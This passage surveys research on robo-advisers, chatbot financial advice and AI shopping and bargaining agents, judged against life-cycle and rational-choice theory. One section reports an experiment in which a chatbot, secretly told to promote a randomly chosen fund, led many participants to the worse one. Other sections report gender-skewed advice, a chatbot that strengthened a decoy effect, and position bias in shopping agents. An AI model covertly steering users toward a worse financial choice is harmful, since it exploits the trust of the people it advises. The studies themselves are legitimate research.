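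### When the adviser only proposes

Some robo-advisers leave the decisions to the client. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies one that a large French asset manager introduced in August 2017 for people with workplace savings plans. The service suggests a portfolio based on a questionnaire, and the saver can accept or decline it. If her portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the service emails her, but it makes no correction until she logs in and approves it.

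Suppose she has €10,000, with 44% in stocks, and stocks then fall by a fifth. She now has €3,520 in stocks and €5,600 in bonds, so stocks make up only 39%. To get back to 44%, she must sell about €490 of bonds and buy stocks, just after losing €880 on them. Portfolio insurers did the opposite in 1987, selling stocks because prices were falling.

By November 2018 about 8,000 companies had access to the service. Of their 646,884 employees, 14,635 had subscribed, and about 175,000 others had begun the process and then declined. Bianchi and Brière call this second group "robo-curious" and use a random sample of 20,000 of them as their main comparison. Their data cover January 2016 to June 2021. (Brière works for Amundi, whose savings accounts supplied the data.)

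Because subscribers chose to join, Bianchi and Brière compared changes in each subscriber's account after she joined with changes in the accounts of the robo-curious over the same months. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. An event such as an inheritance could still have led someone both to subscribe and to invest differently. But the results were similar when the researchers compared subscribers with employees who had ignored the offer, or with people whose employers had never made one.

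Subscribers logged in about 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of 1. Signing up accounted for part of this increase, but a smaller increase remained when the researchers excluded the month of sign-up. Subscribers also changed their portfolios 0.09 more times a month, compared with an average of 0.05.

The alerts provide the most convincing evidence. Bianchi and Brière knew the rule for sending them, so they could work out when each robo-curious saver would have received one. In those months, the robo-curious had about a 10% chance of rebalancing, and subscribers who received the email were 29 percentage points more likely to do so. The alerts also brought subscribers' stock holdings about 4 points closer to their targets, when the average gap was 6.2 points. The robo-curious who made changes tended to move further from their targets.

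Subscribers also earned about 2.6 percentage points more a year, partly because they took more risk during a period when stocks mostly rose. The share of their money in stocks went up by 3 points, from an average of 22%. When Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with the few robo-curious savers whose portfolios were already close to what the service would have recommended, the difference fell to 1.2 points. They attribute the rest to better rebalancing. How much of the gain would continue is uncertain. When they assumed that the returns to taking risk were constant over time, the expected gain from subscribing was only 0.5 to 1 point a year.

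They then calculated what subscribers would have earned if the service had made every recommended change automatically.

| From September 2017 to June 2021 | Cumulative return |
|---|---|
| Automatic rebalancing (calculated) | 12.85% |
| Subscribers who made their own decisions | 12.61% |
| Robo-curious savers with similar starting portfolios | 7.03% |

Letting subscribers decide therefore cost them only about 0.05 percentage points a year on average, but the effect varied widely. Automation would have added at least 2.9 points a year for the 5% who stood to gain the most and cost at least 1.3 points a year for the 5% who stood to lose the most.

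### What a client who can refuse reveals

The automatic service and the one that asks permission produce returns that are hard to tell apart, but they require quite different behavior from their users. A client of one of the companies Hayes studied reaches the theory's portfolio by leaving it alone, while a French subscriber has to read an email, log in and agree to a trade. The subscriber's own behavior has moved towards the model, so the French study is better evidence of Barnesian performativity in people than Hayes's is, although that study's model is only a rule for keeping a portfolio near its target.

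It's less clear that the subscriber has learned anything. In *Do robots make us better investors* (2025), an interview for the Toulouse School of Economics, Bianchi compares the alerts to a fitness tracker that makes people notice their habits. But Bianchi and Brière found no significant change in how often subscribers rebalanced without a recommendation from the service. This may be only because subscribers could rely on an alert to tell them when to act. One test would be to switch off the alerts for a random half of subscribers and see whether they kept rebalancing. Bianchi says it is still an open question whether the extra engagement leads to lasting financial skill.

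Because subscribers can refuse to rebalance, their choices also show when they depart from the model. They rebalanced after 48% of alerts outside bear markets, but after only 22.5% during the falls of late 2018 and early 2020. Markowitz's investor would buy stocks during such falls if her expectations and risk aversion were unchanged. The subscribers may have expected further losses, or found that they disliked risk more than they had said on the questionnaire. With automatic rebalancing, the software would have bought the stocks for them, and their accounts would have looked the same however they felt about the falls.

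Neither study measured people's attitudes to risk before and after they used the service, so neither can show that subscribers became more willing to take risks. Subscribers came to hold a larger share in stocks by accepting a recommendation, and they may have accepted it because they trusted the service or because it corrected a mistaken belief about stocks.

### What if everyone did this?

Robo-advisers mostly buy index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index, usually in proportion to each company's market value. These funds rely on other investors to judge whether shares are worth their price, by researching companies, buying shares that look cheap and selling those that look expensive. If everyone used index funds, nobody would do this research, and prices would no longer reflect what companies were worth. Portfolios designed on the assumption that prices are fair would then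 stop being efficient. Hayes identifies this as possible counterperformativity, since the theory would become less accurate if too many people followed it.

Robo-advisers are too small to cause this by themselves. Hayes cites industry forecasts that they would manage more than $2 trillion by 2020 and over $7 trillion worldwide by 2025. Morningstar estimates that American robo-advisers managed $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, or about 2% of a retail market of $36.8 trillion. They had hardly grown since early 2022, when they managed about $740 billion according to figures in ThinkAdvisor's *18 Top Robo Advisors Ranked From Worst to Best* (2023). J.P. Morgan closed its service in 2023, and Goldman Sachs sold its own in 2024.

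By the end of 2025, American passive funds, which are mostly index funds, held $19.4 trillion, according to Morningstar, while actively managed funds held $16.0 trillion. If index investing on this scale makes prices less accurate, there should be signs of it by now.

Researchers often look for the effects of index funds at the boundary between the Russell 1000, which contains the thousand largest American companies, and the Russell 2000, which contains the next two thousand. A company that just makes it into the Russell 1000 is one of its smallest members, so index funds buy little of it. They buy much more of a slightly smaller company that is among the largest in the Russell 2000. Comparing similar companies on either side of the boundary helps to separate the effect of index funds from other differences.

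Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg studied changes in the membership of these indexes and found that investors do less research on a company when index funds own more of it. According to Alpha Architect's summary, views of the company's regulatory filings fell by 14.1% and analyst reports fell by 10.8%. But the study found no change in three measures of how well prices reflect information. Another study, described in Global Trading's *Are Passive Funds Negatively Impacting the Stock Market*, also used the boundary between the indexes, but found that passive ownership made shares more expensive to trade and their prices more volatile. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a price can vary more from day to day and still respond properly to news.

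Studies of the whole market give more reason for concern. *Passive Investing's Active Problem* (Dubach) reports on research finding that active managers are slow to buy underpriced shares, so each trade moves prices further as index funds grow. Research summarized by Firstlinks finds that money flowing into passive funds raises the share prices of the largest companies and makes those prices more volatile, which discourages professionals from betting against the mispricing. *Mindless Market* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Green, Krishnan and Sturm in which the market eventually becomes unstable as passive investing's share of it grows. That result depends on the model's assumptions, including that passive managers ignore what companies are worth.

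*Don't Blame Indexing for Your Problems* (Lamont, 2026) argues that investors shouldn't worry about the size of the passive share, because active investors still set prices. *How much passive investing is too much* (Powell) explains that, on this view, there is no tipping point short of complete passive ownership. Suppose a market has ten investors who research companies carefully and ninety who trade on hunches. If eighty of the ninety switch to index funds, the passive share rises from zero to 80%, but the ten researchers remain and have fewer bad trades to correct, so prices would probably become more accurate. If the ten researchers switched instead, the passive share would be only 10%, but prices would be much less accurate.

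Only 38% of active funds survived 2025 and beat comparable passive funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds* (2026). This is weak evidence that prices are accurate, since professionals might find it easier to beat index funds if prices were badly wrong. But active managers mostly trade with one another, so when one gains from a mispricing another often loses, and they all charge fees. Most of them could therefore trail the index even if many prices were wrong.

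The effect of robo-advisers therefore depends on what their clients would have done otherwise. Hayes found that the average robo-adviser account held about $20,600 in 2018, compared with roughly $1 million for clients of human advisers, and that many of the companies were looking for first-time investors. Few of these clients would have researched companies themselves. Those who use a robo-adviser instead of picking shares on a hunch may make prices slightly more accurate. The theory would undermine itself only if professional researchers stopped studying companies too, and the drop in analyst reports is a hint that some of them are doing less.

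## Chatbot advice and the choices of those who receive it

A robo-adviser that controls a client's account can buy her an efficient portfolio, but a chatbot can only recommend one. The effect of its advice depends on how far the recommendation is from what she would have done anyway, and on how much of that distance she covers. If she keeps 30% of her savings in stocks, a chatbot recommends 50%, and she moves a quarter of the way, she ends up with 35%. She would also end up with 35% if the chatbot recommended 40% and she moved halfway. Researchers have mostly studied the content of the advice and people's response to it separately.

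### Life-cycle theory

Economists often judge financial advice against *life-cycle theory*, which describes how a rational person would spend, save and invest from her first job until her death. In this theory, each extra dollar she spends in a year matters less to her than the one before, so she keeps her spending steady while her income rises and falls. If she earns $60,000 a year for forty years and then lives for twenty more, with no interest, taxes or state pension, she should spend about $40,000 every year. She also keeps a reserve in case she loses her job.

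Her patience also matters. The *discount factor*, β, measures it as the weight she gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. Economists usually expect β to be slightly below 1.

The theory also covers investment. Future wages are a bit like a safe asset, because for most people they don't rise and fall with the stock market. Suppose she wants to hold stocks worth 30% of her total wealth, including the value of her future wages. At 30 she has $50,000 in savings and future wages worth $950,000, so she would like to own $300,000 of stocks and puts all her savings into them. At 60 she has $700,000 in savings and future wages worth only $300,000. She still wants $300,000 of stocks, but that is now 43% of her savings. The theory therefore implies that nearly everyone should own some stocks, and that the share of savings held in stocks should fall later in life.

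### What GPT-5.2 recommends

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot advice with this theory in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot. In the first, participants described their finances. In the second, they asked how much to spend over the coming year, and in the third, how to invest. The first message averaged 43 words and the other two averaged 27 each.

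The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, a simulated person was assigned the messages of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with her own figures in place of the respondent's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the answer into amounts to spend and invest. The simulation then drew random pay changes, job losses and investment returns, which determined her situation the next year.

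In one example, a 26-year-old has $62,223 after tax and $24,380 in savings. Her messages come from someone who wants to go out more but struggles to justify spending. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The smaller model translates this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for a diversified stock fund.

The table compares the respondents' own finances with the results of following the advice once and of following it every year from age 22.

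| | Respondents now | Advice followed once | Advice followed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who own stocks | About two-thirds | 5 to 10 points more | Over 99% |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 5 points more | Up to 40 points more |
| People with under $10,000 | Over 20% at every age | Fewer at every age | Almost nobody from age 30 |

The striking results are in the last column, but it describes people who have followed a chatbot's advice for their whole adult lives. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and debt management. A real 30-year-old might have only $8,000 because she has just paid the deposit on a flat, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

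The advice fits the broad outline of the theory better than its details. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the preferences that would best explain it and got an annual discount factor, β, of 1.034. Taken literally, this means that satisfaction thirty years from now counts about 2.7 times as much as the same satisfaction today. Advice from the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost the same result. One possible explanation, given in an article from Stanford's business school, is that much of the text these models were trained on describes people saving too little.

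The paper also suggests that the model may recommend high savings because people tend to fall short of their targets. If so, advice that departs from the theory could bring people's behavior closer to it. Suppose the theory calls for saving 10% of income and people save half of what a chatbot recommends. Advice to save 20% would then lead them to save 10%, while the correct advice would lead them to save only 5%.

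GPT-5.2 also relies on rules of thumb. About 31% of its recommended saving rates are multiples of 10%, and 98% of the withdrawals it recommends in retirement are at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule among financial advisers. As a result, simulated people who follow its advice spend too little in old age. When they lose their jobs and their income falls by about half, it advises them to cut spending by a similar proportion, even though they have large reserves for this purpose.

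The advice may even lead people away from the theory when markets move. If rising prices take a portfolio from 50% in stocks to 55%, the owner should usually sell some stock, according to the theory. Earlier research suggests that real households reverse about half of such a change, but people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would reverse almost none of it, because the model mostly gives advice about new savings.

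Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote an "academic" prompt, in which they gave each person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. This prompt lowered β to 0.99 and smoothed spending after job loss and in retirement. In the March version of the paper, they report that with it only 9% of withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings. But the model still let portfolios drift.

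When the researchers added the same financial details to the respondents' own messages and asked for numbers directly, 92% of withdrawals remained at or below 4%, so better information alone doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-5.2 can evidently apply more of the theory than it does in ordinary conversation, much as a model's assumptions about how rational people are depend on its instructions. People who already know enough to ask for advice that closely follows life-cycle theory are the most likely to receive it.

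### Who receives which advice

The researchers repeated the simulation with messages from different groups, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same.

| Messages written by | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with lower rather than higher financial literacy | −$46,000 (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, rather than those who had | −$100,000 (5.7%) | Less saving |
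| Women rather than men | −$60,000 (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |

Men and women might receive different advice because they write different messages, or because the model treats them differently. To separate these explanations, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a given year, the model recommended a share in diversified stocks 1.50 points lower for women's messages labeled as women's than for men's messages labeled as men's. The content of the messages accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, or about two-thirds, and the gender label for the other 0.54.

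For any one person, chance affects the advice more than the gender label does. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. But random differences tend to cancel out over the years, while the label keeps shifting the advice in the same direction. If women followed the advice, they would hold fewer stocks partly because the model gives women more cautious recommendations. As with robo-advisers' clients, their portfolios would then be a poor guide to their own attitude to risk. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the difference in advice reflects a stereotype or a reasonable inference about what women want.

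All these figures are for simulated people who do exactly what the model recommends. The paper states that it measures the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that "we know very little" about whether Americans act on the financial advice they get from AI.

### How far people follow

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a 2024 experiment with 400 South Korean employees. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise the choice. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

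The researchers gave two models the same information about the products. GPT-4 Turbo produced a risky portfolio, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products, and GPT-4o produced a cautious one. Each participant saw one of these portfolios, chosen at random, as a recommendation. The difference between the two groups' own portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations. It would have been 100% if everyone had copied the recommendation they saw.

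About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation. Averaged over all participants, that is about 40% of the distance, close to the measured 37%. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. Participants also overrated their own choices. About 27% thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% were right.

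The advice changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. Participants moved towards whichever of the two portfolios they saw. Since neither was correct for everyone, the experiment shows that advice changes behavior, but not that it makes people more rational.

If American savers followed GPT-5.2 to the same extent, one round of advice would raise their average share in stocks by about 2 percentage points instead of 5. This is a rough guess because it combines different countries, models and tasks. People would have to keep asking for advice and acting on it for the change to be larger.

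### Persuading people to choose the worse fund

Testing whether a chatbot makes choices better or worse requires a decision with a right answer that doesn't depend on risk preferences. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed one in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

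For someone who invests 45 units each time, the comparison is:

Fund A: (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1

Fund B: (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so fund A pays more whatever the market does. For someone who invests all 100 units, the results are 89.2 for fund A and 91.2 for fund B, so fund B always pays more. Fund B becomes the better choice when someone invests more than about 67 units.

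In a study run in April and May 2026, participants chose between funds. Some chose alone, and others discussed the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one fund, picked at random. Other participants talked to a human who would earn a commission if the participant chose a particular fund. Of those who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

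| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot that participants thought their bank provided | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The first chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. Telling participants that a bank's bonus depended on their choice made no significant difference. The professional advisers spoke to only 200 investors, so the results for advisers are less certain.

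Using the chatbot clearly changed people's choices, but the instruction it was given determined the direction of the change. The two results for the first chatbot average 60.8%, slightly below the share of people who chose correctly without help. If the chatbot had made people more rational, it would have led them to the better fund even when it was promoting the other one.

The chatbot also misled people who would probably have chosen well. Among participants for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the first chatbot promoted fund A. Among those for whom fund A was better, only 28.1% chose it without advice, perhaps because they looked only for the lower management fee. The chatbot raised this share to 74.4% when it promoted fund A.

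When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which of two funds was better, without telling it to promote either, it answered correctly 99% of the time. A chatbot that gave its best answer would probably have helped many participants, but none had access to one. If firms pay for chatbots to recommend their products, a more capable model may only be better at defending whichever product its owner prefers.

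### When the chatbot has nothing to sell

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers better evidence that chatbots move people towards correct choices. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty decisions, from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 55th percentile.

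Across all the tasks, the advice also brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This convergence is harder to interpret, because people who receive similar advice may come to agree whether or not the advice is good. Those who received the advice also became more confident in their choices, even on tasks where the right choice depended on their own preferences.

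In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. An adviser may have less to correct when people decide how much to give than when they compare fund fees, because giving depends more on what they care about.

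The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies psychology to public policy, ran an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults to test whether a chatbot reduces familiar errors of judgment (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no chatbot, one could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one had to send it at least one message before answering each question. A fourth group also had to consult Gemini, but for them it was instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

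The most surprising result concerned the *decoy effect*, in which an option that nobody should want makes a similar but better one more popular. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price. Seeing this extra option would not change the choice of someone who ranks the options consistently.

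The decoy had this effect in the group that had to consult a chatbot, but not in the group without one. BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was there to make the cheap one look attractive, which steered people towards the cheap one. With the decoy, it could correctly identify the trick and still recommend the expensive subscription as the most logical choice.

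If this explanation is right, a chatbot that could describe the decoy effect helped to produce it in its users. Their behavior moved away from the textbook model of choice, which is counterperformativity, and towards a psychological model of error, which is Barnesian performativity.

The chatbot reduced three other biases in the group that had to use it:

| What should not affect the answer | Gap without a chatbot | Gap with a required chatbot |
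|---|---|---|
| Having already paid $300 rather than $30 for a room, when a better one is free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Having been unlucky once on the more reliable route to an airport | 32 points | 10 points |
| Seeing 50,000 rather than 100 before guessing how many babies are born in America each day | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The last result may show only that people asked the chatbot for the number, which is about 9,900. More generally, some of the apparent improvement could come from the less patient participants dropping out. Of those who had to use a chatbot, 70% finished the survey, compared with 94% of the group without one, and the people who gave up differed from those who finished.

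### After the advice ends

BIT then took the chatbot away and asked everyone two new questions, one with a decoy among gym memberships and one about a cinema ticket that the participant might already have paid for. The groups no longer differed significantly in either bias. The chatbot had changed people's answers while they used it, but they had apparently learned neither a better way to choose nor its mistake about decoys.

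A chatbot's effect on what people consider important can fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which 200 American adults either thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or saw AI output without being able to interact with it. Those who had a conversation gave more weight to values with a personal focus, although nobody had instructed the chatbots to encourage this. The shift had receded by the next task. Even a temporary shift can matter if someone makes an important decision during the conversation.

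Longer follow-ups rely on self-reports. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Some might have done the same things without the advice. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

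A chatbot's advice can have a longer effect on people's savings than on their habits. Someone who buys an index fund on a chatbot's recommendation may still own it ten years later because she never got round to selling it. Her savings would still resemble those of the investor in life-cycle theory, even if she chose her next fund as she would have before the advice.

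## Agents that buy and bargain for people

Even when a chatbot gives people good advice, they may not follow it. A buying agent is software that acts for them instead by searching, comparing products, sometimes haggling, and paying. Such agents could make a market look more like its textbook model without changing the people who use them.

Suppose five shops sell the same kettle for $30, $32, $34, $36 and $38. People who buy it in whichever shop they pass pay $34 on average. If they all use agents that check every shop, they pay $30, and the other four shops have to match that price or stop selling kettles. The kettle then sells at one price, as in a textbook market, even though the buyers themselves are no better at shopping than before.

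The computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) gave an early form of this expectation in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, which describes AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, called *machina economicus*. *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory* (Burrows, 2015) reports Parkes's example of house-hunting. People find it hard to tell a broker what they want, so a program would show a buyer two houses, ask which she prefers, and repeat this until it had learned her tastes well enough to buy a house for her. Callon's *homo economicus* was a person with calculating equipment, whereas in Parkes's example the equipment does all the calculating and the person only supplies the tastes.

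Parkes told Burrows that he did not expect agents to be fully rational. Many real problems are too complex to solve perfectly, and an agent in a market has to reason about what other agents are doing. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, he wondered how norms would change if "I let my software agent talk to your software agent".

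A buyer's wishes can change when she states them, when the agent interprets them, when it chooses, and when she accepts the result. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider how such changes would affect a whole market. Their benchmark is the economy that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu modeled in 1954, where rational people trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Easier searching should bring real markets closer to this benchmark, but misread wishes could move them further away.

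Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices still reflect what people want if agents' mistakes are independent and average out, and if no buyer is large enough to affect prices alone. Suppose half of 1,000 buyers prefer a red kettle and half a blue one, and each agent has a 10% chance of misreading its owner. On average, 50 people who wanted red get blue and 50 who wanted blue get red. The shops still sell 500 of each, so the mistakes don't change prices, even though 100 people have the wrong kettle. If the agents err only towards red, the shops sell 550 red kettles and 450 blue ones, and red kettles become more expensive, as if tastes had changed.

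### Stating a wish and interpreting it

People can tell an agent what they want or let it learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an online experiment run from February to April 2026. The main analysis covers 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Later, participants chose for themselves from 13 new but similar pairs.

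Ellis and Huang gave a person's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and her instructions to another, and had both predict her later choices. Participants had reason to take the instructions seriously because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

| What the prediction used | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her own instructions | 71% |
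| Instructions that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility equation fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The agent did significantly better with people's choices than with their instructions, but the gap was only 3 points. With answers to just two well-chosen questions, it did as well as it did with the instructions. The gap nearly closed when Claude wrote the instructions, so most of it comes from people's difficulty in describing their preferences. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as people's and used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance".

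Some people's choices also fit the theory better than others'. Suppose a person prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. If both chances are a quarter as large, she is choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, she should still prefer the $30 option, because both options' expected utilities are divided by four, but many people switch to the $40 option. Each person in the experiment had four opportunities to make this general kind of reversal, and three quarters made at least one.

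For people who made no such reversals, the agent given instructions was about as accurate as the agent shown choices. Each reversal lowered the first agent's accuracy by about 4 points and the second's by under 3. An agent would therefore be about 7 points more accurate for someone who made all four reversals if she showed it her choices instead of giving it instructions. Delegation works best for people who already resemble the textbook model. The accuracy figures don't show whether the agents' mistakes also made people who did make reversals look more rational. Researchers could check this by counting how often the agents themselves made reversals.

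The agent's interpretation also depends on which company built it. When Ellis and Huang supplied both kinds of information and they pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Participants were poor at judging which method suited them. When one agent was more accurate than the other, only 56% of people had delegated to the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

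Choosing a house or a partner is more complex than choosing between two lotteries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which software "clones" of people search for good matches among an unlimited number of other clones. If enough qualities matter, even small errors in the clones make this search produce worse matches than meeting two people in person.

### Bargaining

Companies now offer consumers agents that search for and evaluate products. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) names two, Muse and Instinct. Public data on what such agents buy are scarce, so the best evidence comes from markets that researchers set up.

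In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices brought books to exchange. Each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and a Claude agent then traded for them. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of the possible pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

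An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used money. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they would buy or sell and at what prices. Their agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking back with them. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

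For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65, though what the buyer and seller wanted had not changed.

People who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that favorable to Opus would happen by chance about one time in six, so the sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

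In Project Deal, sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more. Once the researchers accounted for asking prices, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The sellers' personalities seem to have affected the results through the prices they named rather than the tone they requested. This would be consistent with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), cited by Ellis and Huang, which found that people differ considerably in how well they state their preferences and that these differences carry through to what their agents achieve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies supply contracts, also cites the experiment as showing that results continue to vary from one owner to another.

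An owner may also misstate her wishes on purpose. Suppose a bike is worth $40 to its seller and $60 to a buyer, so a sale creates a gain of $20. If the buyer tells her agent that the bike is worth only $45 to her, to stop it from paying more, and the seller tells his agent that it is worth $55 to him, the agents will never agree and the $20 gain will be lost. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom", because an owner can choose an agent's goals much more freely than a human negotiator's.

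Honest agents with the same idea of fairness can also fail to agree on a price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model of agents that have different information about what a product is worth to the buyer. Suppose both agents know the seller's cost is $40, and both aim to split the gain equally. The buyer's agent estimates the product is worth $60 to her, so it will pay up to $50. The seller's agent estimates it is worth $80 to her, so it asks for $60. There is no sale, although the buyer and seller would both have gained from one.

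It's therefore not obvious what a bargaining agent should resemble. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* judges agents by whether they serve their owners' interests. It uses a game-theoretic equilibrium in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs as offers arrive. Companies may want gentler agents. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before letting its own agents haggle, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how to defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent that bargains this way would, by design, be less self-interested than the textbook buyer.

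### Choosing among products

When prices are fixed, the textbook buyer compares all the offers and takes the best one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers contacted agents for up to 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, to find one with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

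When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. In standard economic models, a buyer can never lose from having more options, since she can ignore the extra ones. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and some chose poorly which ones to contact.

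The agents also tended to accept the first offer, between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Waiting for more offers has little value when they are all alike, but an agent that doesn't wait can't know whether they are. Bansal and colleagues call this behavior satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough, so the agents resembled his account of human decisions more than the textbook account.

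In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how three AI models choose products on a mock shopping site, which showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked each model to pick a good product for "a typical person", and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then fitted the choices with an equation that treats the buyer as noisily rational, which can be used to calculate how often each model would pick each of eight identical products. If position didn't matter, each product would be picked 12.5% of the time.

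| Model | Most favored position | Least favored position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The effect also persisted when they received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page.

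In other ways the agents behaved much as theory predicts. They preferred cheaper and better-rated products, and a 10% price increase would reduce a minor product's sales by about 14% to 19%, which is similar to estimates for human shoppers. When products differed only in price, GPT-4.1 chose the cheapest about 91% of the time, even when the difference was small. Position seems to matter most when products differ in several ways and none is clearly the best. The fitted equation implies that GPT-4.1 would buy a $38 kettle in the top left corner about six times as often as a comparable $30 one in the model's least favored position. That would make price competition in the five-shop example much weaker.

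These studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare products more carefully. But switching to a new model can also change a market. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one, and sales in the mock store shifted substantially between products. An economist with only the sales figures might conclude that consumers' tastes had changed.

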